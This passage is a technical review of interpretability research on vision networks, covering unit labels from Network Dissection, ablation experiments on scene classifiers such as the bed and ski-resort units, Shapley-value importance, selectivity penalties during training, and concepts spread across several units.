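About half of the units changed concept, but the new labels may not have caused all of these changes. The 139 units that kept their concept and the 117 that changed add up to all 256 units in the layer, so the count must include units whose best match was below the cut-off of 0.04. The best match for such a unit may be nearly arbitrary, and a slight difference in its responses could produce another. Some units would probably also change concept if training continued on the same photographs, and without that baseline it is hard to tell how many changes the new labels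 caused. The shift towards dogs under ImageNet and towards farm animals under Places is stronger evidence that the labels had an effect, because random changes would be unlikely to follow the training categories.

### Training without labels

In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the data themselves, so people don't have to label them. For example, a network can learn to restore the colours of a photograph that has been turned grey, or to work out how tiles cut from a photograph were arranged. Bau and colleagues dissected AlexNets trained on ten such tasks, including these two, predicting the sound that goes with a video frame, tracking patches through a video and putting frames in order.

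All of these networks had many texture units and few object units, and none came close to the number of concepts matched by an AlexNet trained on ImageNet or Places. The best match in each of the top three categories of concept, with its IoU, was as follows for four of the tasks:

| Task | Best matches |
|---|---|
| Predicting sound | Chequered texture 10.2%, car 6.3%, head 6.1% |
| Solving puzzles | Head 9.1%, perforated texture 8.5%, sky 6.9% |
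| Restoring colour | Dotted texture 14.0%, head 5.6%, sky 4.8% |
| Tracking | Chequered texture 16.7%, grass 12.0%, red 10.0% |

Bau and colleagues propose that units represent whatever concepts the task requires. Cars and people make sounds, so units that respond to them help a network predict sound. The position of a head helps a network arrange the tiles of a puzzle. Textures might be enough for tracking and for restoring colour.

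They also mention that the colour-restoring network has almost no colour units. This is poor support for their proposal, because the network only receives grey photographs and can't respond to a colour that isn't in its input, whatever its task requires. If anything, predicting colours would seem to require units for them.

The comparison between labelled and unlabelled training also mixes the effects of task and data. Several of the self-supervised networks learned from video frames, which may contain different objects from those in ImageNet and Places. Still, ten different tasks produced the same general result, so the choice of pictures is probably not the whole explanation.

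A caption often names several objects but doesn't indicate where they are, so it contains more object information than a scene label and less than a set of boxes. Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet from scratch as part of a system that writes captions, using COCO photographs with five captions each. Many object units emerged in its last convolutional layer. This is consistent with the idea that what units detect depends on the content of the labels, but it can't show whether scene labels are better or worse than captions, because no network with the same architecture was trained on scene labels for the same photographs.

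Bau and colleagues also tested whether networks with more object units are more useful for other tasks. They froze each network and fitted a linear classifier to its last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions, such as walking the dog. Networks that matched more objects tended to do better, but the labelled and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters on their chart, and the gap between them could alone produce much of this correlation. The best network for actions was the ImageNet ResNet, which matches fewer objects than the Places one. In the extended version, Bau and colleagues suggest that the likely reason is a better fit between concepts and task, since Places networks did better on two sets of scene photographs and ImageNet networks did better on a set of object photographs.

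### Networks that generate scenes

The networks described so far that were trained without labels had few object units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports a different result for networks that generate images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the second network learns to distinguish these images from real photographs. The generator learns to make images that the second network classifies as real, and it never receives object or scene labels.

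The researchers examined a generator trained on 2.2 million photographs of kitchens. It uses 15 convolutional layers to turn 512 random numbers into a 256 × 256-pixel picture. They scored its units as they had scored VGG-16's, but against the objects in the finished pictures. In the fifth layer, 19 units matched objects, 41 matched parts, six matched colours and one matched a material. The objects and parts included ovens and chairs. One unit matched windows, and its highest activation predicted with 78.2 per cent accuracy whether the picture would contain a large window. However, the generator often drew windows without this unit, so other units must also be able to produce them.

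Object units are most common near the end of a scene network, but in a generator, which turns random numbers into pixels, object and part units are most common in the middle. The generator's fifth layer also has more than twice as many part units as object units, perhaps because drawing an oven requires putting its door and top in the right places, while recognising a kitchen only requires detecting an oven.

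A unit in a generator could still match an object by coincidence, so the researchers altered the units. In a second generator, trained on photographs of churches, they set to zero the 20 fourth-layer units that best matched trees. This reduced the number of tree pixels across 10,000 generated pictures by 53.3 per cent. Buildings stayed the same, and where a tree disappeared, the generator filled in the wall and windows behind it. The 20 units therefore help to produce trees specifically, though nearly half of the tree pixels remained without them.

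The researchers could also add objects. When they switched on 20 door units at a chosen position, a door usually appeared if the position was on a building, especially over an existing window, but almost never if it was in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the units therefore depends on what the rest of the network is generating at that position.

These experiments show that object units don't require scene labels, but scene categories may still have played a role, because each generator learned from photographs already sorted into a single category, such as kitchens or churches. A generator trained on unsorted photographs would be a cleaner test. The number of object units in a generator also can't be compared directly with the number in a scene network, since one scene category contains far fewer kinds of object than 365 categories do.

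Like the generators, the self-supervised AlexNets were trained without labels, but they developed few object units. This may be because their tasks depend less on objects. A network can restore plausible colours from textures alone, whereas a generated kitchen without a recognisable oven or cupboard would be easy to tell from a photograph. On this account, objects are useful to a network both for predicting scene labels and for generating whole scenes. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two groups also differ in architecture, training data and scoring.

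### Vision transformers and image-text models

These comparisons cover only convolutional networks trained with methods from the 2010s. They do not include vision transformers, which divide a photograph into patches and repeatedly exchange information between them, or the large image-text models that learn to match photographs with captions. The experiments therefore do not show whether scene training still has an advantage over object training in these newer networks.

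The older results give reasons to doubt that the advantage would be large. It had already shrunk considerably between AlexNet and ResNet, and the captioning network developed many object units without any scene labels. The poor results of self-supervised training may not carry over either, because Bau and colleagues tested early self-supervised tasks. A fair retest would train the same transformer once on Places and once on ImageNet, and would have to define a unit. The closest equivalent of an activation map would be one coordinate of the network's internal values, read at every patch, but the batch normalisation result shows that a change in architecture can alter how well single coordinates match concepts while barely changing accuracy.

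## Removing units to test whether they matter

The crowdworkers of 2014 and Network Dissection identified what units respond to, but neither could show whether the network relies on those units. To test this directly, researchers use ablation. They set a unit's output to zero for every image, leave the other weights unchanged, and measure what the network can no longer do. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had already tried this on a detection network, and in 2018 ablation led to a dispute about whether selective units deserve much attention.

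### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorise their training images. They suspected that memorising networks depend more on each single unit. To make some networks memorise, they shuffled some of the training labels. They then removed more and more units from the trained networks in random order. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct ones. Among 200 networks trained on identical, correctly labelled data, the five that did best on new images also withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

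If good networks depend little on any one unit, units with striking responses may not be important either. To check, Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a class selectivity score:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>−max</sub> is its mean activation on all other classes. The score is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

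Class selectivity is different from selectivity for an object. Suppose a bed unit in a scene network averages 3 on bedrooms and 0.5 on all other scenes. Its class selectivity is (3 − 0.5) / (3 + 0.5), or 0.71. A unit for people might average 3 on its strongest category and 2 on the others, since people appear in most kinds of scene. Its class selectivity is (3 − 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.2, even if it responds only to people.

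The researchers removed units from three networks. One was a small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), one was an 11-layer convolutional network for tiny photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10), and one was a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each unit, they compared its selectivity with how much its removal increased the network's error on test images. The rank correlation between the two was close to zero (0.095) in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network, so more selective units tended to matter less there. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others.

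Mixing layers could by itself produce a negative correlation, because selectivity rises with depth while ablations do more damage in early layers. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation within each layer. Most of the negative relation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. Results were similar with mutual information, which also counts small amounts of information a unit carries about many classes.

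Morcos and colleagues conclude that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance, that selective units might even be harmful, and that methods which try to understand networks through such units "may be misleading". However, they measured selectivity only for classes and say it is unclear whether the result extends to features. This caveat matters a great deal for scene networks, where "bedroom" is a class but a bed is an unlabelled feature.

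### One bed unit among 365 categories

Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied later that year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They removed units from AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, each trained from scratch on either ImageNet or Places365, and recorded accuracy both overall and for each category.

Unit 115 in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

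Two severe losses barely change the overall accuracy because each category is a small part of the test set, which has 200 photographs for each of 365 categories, or 73,000 in all. A loss of 23 points for youth hostels is 46 photographs, and a loss of 15 points for bedrooms is 30. Together, these 76 photographs are about 0.1 per cent of the test set, so they account for about half of the total drop of 0.2 points. The rest is spread over other categories, and a few categories improved slightly, with no apparent connection to beds.

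The same arithmetic puts selective units at a disadvantage when units are ranked by their effect on overall accuracy. If removing a unit made the network unable to recognise one category but left the others unaffected, overall accuracy would fall by at most 1/365, or 0.27 percentage points. A unit whose removal lowered accuracy in every category by half a point would look nearly twice as important.

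This reconciles the two studies for networks with hundreds of categories, including the ImageNet network that Morcos and colleagues tested. It works less well for their other two networks, which had only ten categories each. Removing a unit essential to one category could lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, which would be easy to see, yet many highly selective units in the digit network had almost no effect when removed. Zhou and colleagues didn't repeat their analysis on digits or CIFAR-10. The more likely explanation for these networks is that other units could do the same job.

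Many other units behave like the bed unit. Removing any one conv5 unit from the scene network lowered overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, it lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points. The largest drop was 50 points, on the waterfall category, after removing a unit that responds to waterfalls. Accuracy on fountains and hot springs also fell. In the object network, a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background mattered for classifying ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

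Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 categories exaggerates how specific a unit is, because some category will always do worse than the rest, even if only by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the Network Dissection experiment, then zeroed one direction at a time and rotated back. The worst-hit category lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit. Overall accuracy also fell less, but the difference was tiny. Removing a unit therefore concentrates the damage on a few categories more than removing an arbitrary direction does.

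The researchers also removed several units for each category, one after another, each time choosing the remaining unit whose removal lowered the category's score most. Categories lost about 28 points on average after five units were removed, and more than 40 after ten. Removing random units made almost no difference. The paper describes only one set of test photographs, so the researchers probably chose the units on the same images they used for scoring. That would make these losses somewhat too large, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

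### Which units do the damage

Zhou and colleagues then looked for properties that predict how much damage an ablation does. They compared class selectivity, the IoU with the best-matching concept from Network Dissection, and the weight norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights. In the scene-trained AlexNet the relations ran as follows:

| Property of the unit | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit category |
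|---|---|---|
| Higher class selectivity | Less | More |
| Higher IoU with a concept | Less | More, but a weaker relation |
| Larger weight norm | More | More |

The middle column shows the same result in a scene network that Morcos and colleagues found, and the right column shows the opposite. Removing a more selective unit does less harm on average but more harm to the category that depends on it. Zhou and colleagues take the weaker relation for concepts as a sign that units aligned with a concept contribute to many categories. One would expect this of an object such as a bed, which is useful for recognising hotel rooms and hostels as well as bedrooms.

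The concepts a unit responds to also help predict which category its removal will hurt most. The researchers trained five copies of the scene network from different random starting weights. Using the conv5 units of three copies, they fitted a classifier to predict this category from a unit's IoU with each of 1,198 concepts. It was right for 38.7 per cent of the 512 units in the other two copies, compared with 0.3 per cent for random guessing among 365 categories. Classifiers that used a unit's selectivity for each category, or its correlation with each category's score, were right for 38.1 and 38.3 per cent. These differences amount to two or three units, though Zhou and colleagues say that concepts performed best.

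The result is still useful evidence about scene networks. The classifier works from a list of concepts that contains no information about a network's later layers, yet it identifies the most damaged category in almost two out of five cases, in networks it was not trained on, so the link between beds and bedrooms must be similar from one training run to the next.

How much a category depends on one unit also varies with the training procedure. Zhou and colleagues added dropout to conv5 as well, at a rate of 0.5, so that the network could not rely on any single unit. The worst-hit categories then lost much less accuracy when a unit was removed, and Network Dissection found far fewer units that matched a concept. The network's overall accuracy fell by two points, and units in the preceding layer became more important to single categories. Batch normalisation also reduced the damage from removing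 units, in all the convolutional layers. Both results suggest that a strong effect on one category and a clear match with one concept tend to occur together.

### Taking the ski resort apart

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* tests whether a handful of units is enough to recognise a scene, a question that *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units* leaves largely open. The test uses the scene-trained VGG-16 whose aeroplane unit could pick out aeroplanes in ImageNet despite its low IoU. The training labels closest to an aeroplane were "airfield", "airport terminal", "hangar", "landing deck" and "runway", and photographs in these categories don't always show an aeroplane.

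For each scene category, the researchers measured how removing units affected the network's ability to choose between two answers, such as "ski resort" and "not a ski resort". Ordinary accuracy would be useless here because only one test photograph in 365 shows a ski resort, so a program that always answered "not a ski resort" would be right 99.7 per cent of the time. They instead used balanced accuracy, as they had for the aeroplane unit, which averages the share of ski resorts recognised and the share of other scenes rejected.

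A program that labels no image a ski resort recognises none of the ski resorts and rejects all the other scenes, so it scores ½ (0 + 100) = 50 per cent. Labelling every image a ski resort also scores 50 per cent, as does tossing a coin, on average. A network with no information about ski resorts therefore scores about 50 per cent, and a higher score means it is better at distinguishing them from other scenes.

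The researchers removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and ranked them by how much accuracy on ski resorts fell. They ranked the units using training photographs and used other photographs to measure the effect of removing groups of units, so a unit that had ranked high by luck would not inflate the result. The four most important units match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

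| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort, balanced accuracy | All 365 categories, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The intact network scored 81.4 per cent, where chance is 50. Removing four of its 512 units lowered the score to 64 per cent, and removing 20 lowered it to 53.5. With only those 20 units, the network scored 77.7 per cent, keeping 88 per cent of its margin over chance, although it could hardly recognise anything else. Other categories showed the same pattern. Removing each category's 20 most important units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

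The task is fairly easy, which makes the high score of the 20 remaining units less surprising. Most of the other 364 categories are scenes such as kitchens, offices and beaches, and a network that detected only snow and mountains could reject nearly all of them. Distinguishing ski resorts from snowy mountains would be harder and might require many more units.

The researchers also chose the 20 units for their importance, not for how well they match objects. The figures show that the network's ability to recognise ski resorts is concentrated in a few units, but not that all 20 respond to something with a name. The evidence that important units match nameable concepts comes from what the top four respond to and from a comparison across the whole layer. Units that ranked among the four most important for many categories tended to have a higher IoU with a concept, while units that were important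 to one category or none matched concepts less well.

The overall accuracy also suggests that scenes share units. It fell by 0.7 points when the 20 units were removed. Ski resorts make up 1/365 of the test photographs, so they can account for at most 0.27 of those points, and the rest must come from other scenes. This fits the 2014 suggestion that objects are a distributed code for scenes, in which the same tree unit helps identify ski resorts, parks and forests.

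The researchers also ran an experiment in which they altered images instead of removing units. An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network misclassify it. The researchers attacked a photograph of a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, people's heads and sofas at places where the image contained none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important for the original and false categories. Because the attacks didn't force any units to zero, this agreement makes it less likely that the ranking was an artefact of ablation.

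### What a zero stands for

Zeroing a unit removes its information about the image, which is the effect being tested, but it also passes later layers a replacement value that may distort their output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing can make the network respond as if it had received a different image, or a combination of features that never occurred in training.

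They compare several replacements:

- zero;
- the component's average value;
- its value on another, randomly chosen input;
- the constant that does the least damage to the network's output, which they call optimal ablation.

None of these replacement values contains information about the current input, so they all delete the same amount. If one does more damage than the best constant, the excess must be spoofing. Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2-small, a language model, on a task of completing sentences with the right name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 per cent of the damage done by zeroing and 33.0 per cent of the damage done by the average, so most of the apparent importance came from the replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a language model's components, and repeats its main experiments with averages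 for this reason.

These percentages probably don't carry over to scene networks. In AlexNet and VGG-16, every convolutional layer ends with a ReLU, which turns negative sums into zeros, so a unit outputs zero wherever its pattern is missing, and later layers often receive that value. Using a unit's average output instead is more unusual, because it adds a weak response to beds, for example, to every photograph, including those of beaches. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that zeroing units did significantly less damage than substituting the average, so they used zero throughout.

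Zero is a normal value for a unit in a scene network, but it isn't neutral. A bed unit also outputs zero when a room has no bed, so ablating it in a photograph of a bedroom is closer to hiding the bed than to removing information about whether there is one. The pillows and bedside lamps that other units detect may then make an odd combination. Some of the 15 points lost on bedrooms could come from this false evidence against a bed. The best constant might be a small positive value that indicates neither the presence nor the absence of a bed, and using it would probably lose fewer points.

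The two scene studies report results only for zeroing, so the size of the effect is unknown. This doesn't undermine their main finding, because a false signal from the bed unit could not change the answer if the later layers ignored the unit. However, 15 points is not a clean measure of how much information the unit supplies.

### Units that can stand in for each other

Redundancy can cause the opposite error, making an object seem less important than it is. A network may have several units for one object, such as the six lamp units in the 2014 scene network. If any one of them is enough to recognise a hotel room, removing another changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them one by one would conclude that lamps don't matter.

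Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units singly and in pairs from a handwritten-digit network whose first hidden layer has only 20 units. Removing a single unit lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 44.5 points, and often hurt some digits much more than others. Removing some pairs did more damage than the sum of the two units' separate effects. In one case, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes after losing both units, though it had classified those sixes correctly after losing either one alone.

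The same paper describes a test of whether a network can recover from losing units. The researchers removed a quarter of the units in one layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and then retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, its top-5 accuracy was within one percentage point of the original. Even with about 80 per cent of the layer removed, accuracy after retraining was less than four points below the original. Ablation without retraining therefore shows which units a network currently relies on, but not whether it could learn to do without them.

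One way to deal with redundancy is to remove a unit from many different groups and average the effects. This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. For a network with *n* units, the value of unit *i* is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where *S* runs over all groups of units that leave out *i*, and *V*(*S*) is the network's performance with only the units in *S* working. The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts how many groups have the same size as *S*, so that each group size has equal weight.

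A network might have two bed units, either of which is enough for it to recognise a bedroom, so that performance is 1 if at least one works and 0 if neither does. Removing one unit from the intact network changes nothing, so single ablation gives both an importance of zero. The Shapley value averages the gain from adding a unit when its partner is absent, which is 1, and when its partner is already working, which is 0. Each unit therefore gets ½, and the two values add up to the intact network's performance, as Shapley values should.

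Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated these values for the 17,216 units of Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. There are too many groups of units to test them all, so they removed units in randomly sampled orders and concentrated on those that might be among the most important. They replaced each removed unit's output with its average rather than zero. Removing the ten units with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random units had no effect.

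Removing ten units out of 17,216 can thus halve a network's overall accuracy, even though Zhou and colleagues found no conv5 unit in AlexNet whose removal lowered accuracy by as much as one point. But the ranking covers every layer, and Morcos and colleagues had found that early layers matter more than later ones, so the ten may well include units for simple patterns that the rest of the network depends on. The result is evidence that a few units matter far more than the rest, but not that those few are object units.

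In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values to measure how evenly a network's units contribute to its performance. They trained digit-classification networks with 200 hidden units, penalizing large weights in some of the networks. With the penalty, removing the 40 units with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to chance level, while removing the other 160 did not reduce it. Without the penalty, accuracy was still 50 per cent after the top 40 were removed. The penalty had made the network depend on a few units, several of which contributed to classifying many digits.

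Dixit and colleagues also found that the size of a unit's weights doesn't reliably indicate its importance. The correlation was high in networks trained with a penalty, but almost absent in those trained without one and with about as many units as the task requires. The weight norm that predicted damage well in the scene-trained AlexNet may therefore fail in a network trained differently. They studied a digit classifier, a large language model and a face generator, but no scene classifier. They add that individual Shapley values can't show whether two units overlap, because the two units in the example would also get ½ each if each did half of the job alone. Detecting overlap requires a separate analysis of pairs.

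### Training a network to be less selective

All of these methods start from a trained network. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, the lead author of the 2018 study, argue that this leaves open whether selective units help a network and whether it has to develop them. Ablation only shows what happens when a network loses a unit that the other units were trained alongside. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed selectivity during training in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020).

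Training normally adjusts the weights to reduce a single quantity, the classification loss, which is large when the network gives the right class a low probability. They added a term for selectivity:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\, \mu_{SI}$$

Here *μ*<sub>SI</sub> is the class selectivity of the units, averaged first within each layer and then across layers. If *α* is negative, selectivity increases the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive *α* has the opposite effect. The term leaves out the output layer, which has to be selective to identify the class.

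They trained 20 copies of each network at each setting. An 18-layer ResNet trained without the penalty on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57 per cent. With a moderate penalty, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, about a third of the normal level, accuracy was the same as without the penalty, and it fell only when selectivity went below about 0.10.

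The result on CIFAR-10 was similar but weaker. In a 20-layer ResNet, the researchers could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, while reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by two percentage points. A network similar to VGG-16 lost half a point when its selectivity fell to a fifth. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. On Tiny ImageNet, even the smallest increase they tried lowered accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25 per cent.

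A network could lower the penalty by rotating its axes, which would make single units less selective but keep the same information in combinations of them. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks with and without the penalty using a method that ignores rotations, and found differences that a rotation could not explain. They also searched for the most selective weighted combination of units, and its selectivity fell as the penalty grew. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

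The last two convolutional layers, where scene networks have most of their object units, were an exception. The maximum there stayed nearly the same whatever the penalty, so selective directions may have survived in these layers, and the penalty may only have moved them away from single units.

These results are compatible with the finding about the bed unit. A network that has learned to recognise bedrooms partly through one unit will do worse without it, but another network could learn to recognise them without any such unit. The rotation experiment in Network Dissection also suggested that such units aren't necessary, since a scene network retrained on randomly mixed activations was almost as accurate as before. Leavitt and Morcos show that image classification doesn't require many selective units, though Zhou and colleagues show that a particular network does use them.

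It is uncertain how far this applies to objects in scene networks, because Leavitt and Morcos trained no network on Places and penalised selectivity only for the classes in the training labels. In a scene network those classes are scenes, so the penalty would be large for a unit that responds only to bedrooms and small for the people unit in the earlier example, which has a class selectivity of 0.2 however closely it matches people. Such a penalty might favour units for common objects over units for single scenes. To find out whether a scene network needs object units, researchers would have to penalise selectivity for labelled objects during training, which requires pixel masks or at least a list of the objects in each picture.

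*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) draws the broader conclusion that class selectivity in single units may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks work. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this conclusion. It tracked selectivity throughout training and found that selectivity is important for learning during the early epochs, the first passes through the data. The experiments with the penalty had mostly measured networks at the end of training. Selective units might help a network learn at first and become less necessary later, in which case ablating them in a finished network would understate their contribution.

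## Concepts spread over several units

A network without selective units, like those of Leavitt and Morcos, may spread its information about an object over several units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how much more a group of units reveals about a concept than the best single unit does. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using photographs and labels from the Broden dataset.

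Fong and Vedaldi begin by comparing the number of units in a layer with the number of concepts a network may need, which is usually far larger. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 units, and they tested 1,189 concepts, more than four for every unit. If the layer carries information about all of these concepts, they can't each have their own unit.

There are too few units for each of Broden's concepts to have its own, but a network trained to name objects may not represent many of those concepts. The count also doesn't show that any particular concept, such as "bed", is spread over several units. To test that, Fong and Vedaldi had to fit combinations of units and score them.

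### A weighted sum of units

Their model takes the regions where each unit is strongly active and adds them up with weights:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *A*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) is the activation map of unit *k* for photograph *x*, and *T*<sub>k</sub> is the Network Dissection threshold, which the unit exceeds at 0.5 per cent of positions. The term 𝟙[...] is 1 where the unit exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a position counts as part of the concept when this number is above ½, that is, when the sum is positive.

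Suppose a lampshade unit has a weight of 2 for "lamp" and a window unit has a weight of −3. At a position where only the lampshade unit is active, the sum is 2 and the output is 0.88, so the position counts as lamp. Where both are active, perhaps because the lampshade unit has responded to a bright window, the sum is −1 and the output is 0.27, so the window unit's negative weight corrects the lampshade unit's error.

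Using a single unit is the special case where that unit's weight is 1 and all the others are 0 ("one-hot" weights). The output is then 0.73 where the unit is active and exactly 0.5 elsewhere, so the mask is the unit's own region. The best possible combination therefore does at least as well as the best single unit on the photographs used for fitting.

Fong and Vedaldi learned a separate set of weights for each of the 682 concepts that have pixel masks, leaving the network unchanged. They fitted the weights on some photographs and computed IoU on others. For each of the 1,189 concepts, they also fitted a classifier that predicts whether a photograph contains the concept. It uses each unit's average activation over the whole map, without a threshold.

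### How many units a concept needs

On average, the combinations did better than the best single unit on both tasks, in every layer. Even for colours, some combinations did up to four times as well. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination equalled or beat the best unit:

| Task | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
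| Deciding whether it is present | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

In conv5, the best single unit outlined the concept better than the fitted combination of units in almost a quarter of cases. Fong and Vedaldi attribute these failures to the fitting. The concepts involved either have very few training examples, often between 10 and 100, or cover less than 1 per cent of an image.

The gain in IoU may be partly due to area. One unit can mark only 0.5 per cent of all positions, while 16 units together can mark up to 8 per cent, so a combination can cover more of a large object even if its units match the object no better. The presence task has no threshold and so avoids this problem, and combinations still did at least as well on it for 88.1 per cent of concepts in conv5. The advantage of combinations is therefore real, though the IoU figures probably exaggerate it.

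To find out how many units a concept needs, the researchers kept only the units with the largest weights, positive or negative, and fitted the weights again. In conv5, IoU peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For most kinds of concept, deciding whether the concept was present took more units, with accuracy levelling off by about 50, but scenes needed only about 15.

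These numbers are rough. For the masks, the researchers tried 8, 16 and 32 units but nothing in between, and the score for parts and materials fell when they added more. Extra units can't remove information, so the fall must come from the fitting, which Fong and Vedaldi describe as less stable with more weights to learn. The numbers are still of the same order as the sizes of the groups that Agrawal and colleagues and the genetic algorithm selected in detection networks.

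Single units also miss many examples of their concept. When Fong and Vedaldi computed IoU for each photograph separately, the best unit for dogs scored zero on many pictures of dogs, often because no part of its map passed the threshold. Network Dissection's pooled IoU hides these misses. The researchers then looked at photographs from each tenth of the range of non-zero scores. For dogs and aeroplanes, masks from the combination of units were informative even in most of the low-scoring photographs, while the single unit's masks made sense only in the higher-scoring ones.

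The labels from Network Dissection still have some use. For 82 per cent of the concepts in conv5, a unit's IoU with the concept correlated significantly with its weight in the combination, counting negative weights as zero. A unit labelled "dog" is therefore usually important in the combination of units that represents dogs.

Fong and Vedaldi repeated the test on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, each trained once on ImageNet and once on Places365, and on five self-supervised AlexNets. Combinations of units improved on single units by a factor of two to four in the networks trained with labels and five to six in the self-supervised ones. They conclude that self-supervised networks spread concepts over more units. This would help explain why Network Dissection found so few object units in them, although the ratio may also be large just because the best single unit scored very low. They don't say whether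 networks trained on scene labels spread concepts more or less widely than those trained on object labels.

### Units that respond to several things

A single unit can serve several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi counted how often each unit was the best one for a concept. In the first layer, units were the best for an average of 10.7 concepts on the mask task and 18.6 on the presence task. About 15 per cent of units in that layer were the best for at least 20 concepts on the mask task and at least 30 on the presence task, while many units in the later layers were never the best for any concept.

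This count is a poor measure of how well a unit represents its concepts, since every concept has a best unit even if every unit represents it poorly. It also doesn't distinguish a unit with several meanings from one with a single broad meaning. Unit 66 in conv5 responds to sheep, horses and cows, but its best regions are all torsos of farm animals, a single idea that Broden has no label for.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to separate these cases by describing each unit with a logical formula. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained to classify scenes on Places365. They used 1,105 concepts, along with the threshold and IoU score from Network Dissection.

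A formula joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, and its mask is computed from their masks. "Water OR river" covers every pixel with either label, and adding "AND NOT blue" removes the blue ones. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to attach each new one (OR, AND, AND NOT), there are about 12 billion three-concept formulas, counting different orders separately, which is far too many to try them all.

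Mu and Andreas used beam search. The program scores all single concepts against the unit's region and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with every other concept in every permitted way, scores the results and keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas contain ten concepts.

Average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, which rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula includes baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and similar places but excludes football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

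The researchers then inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units by hand:

| What the unit responds to | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names | 50 | Towers, or things found in bathrooms |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | Cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | Water that isn't blue |
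| At least some unrelated things | 40 | – |

The last group, 31 per cent of the sample, consists of polysemantic units, which have several meanings. The 28 units in the second row are the kind Efros hoped for in 2015, because they respond to something visual that the labels don't name. Someone who read only the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" would probably have called that unit polysemantic, so the 31 per cent figure depends on how readily the inspectors spotted a common element.

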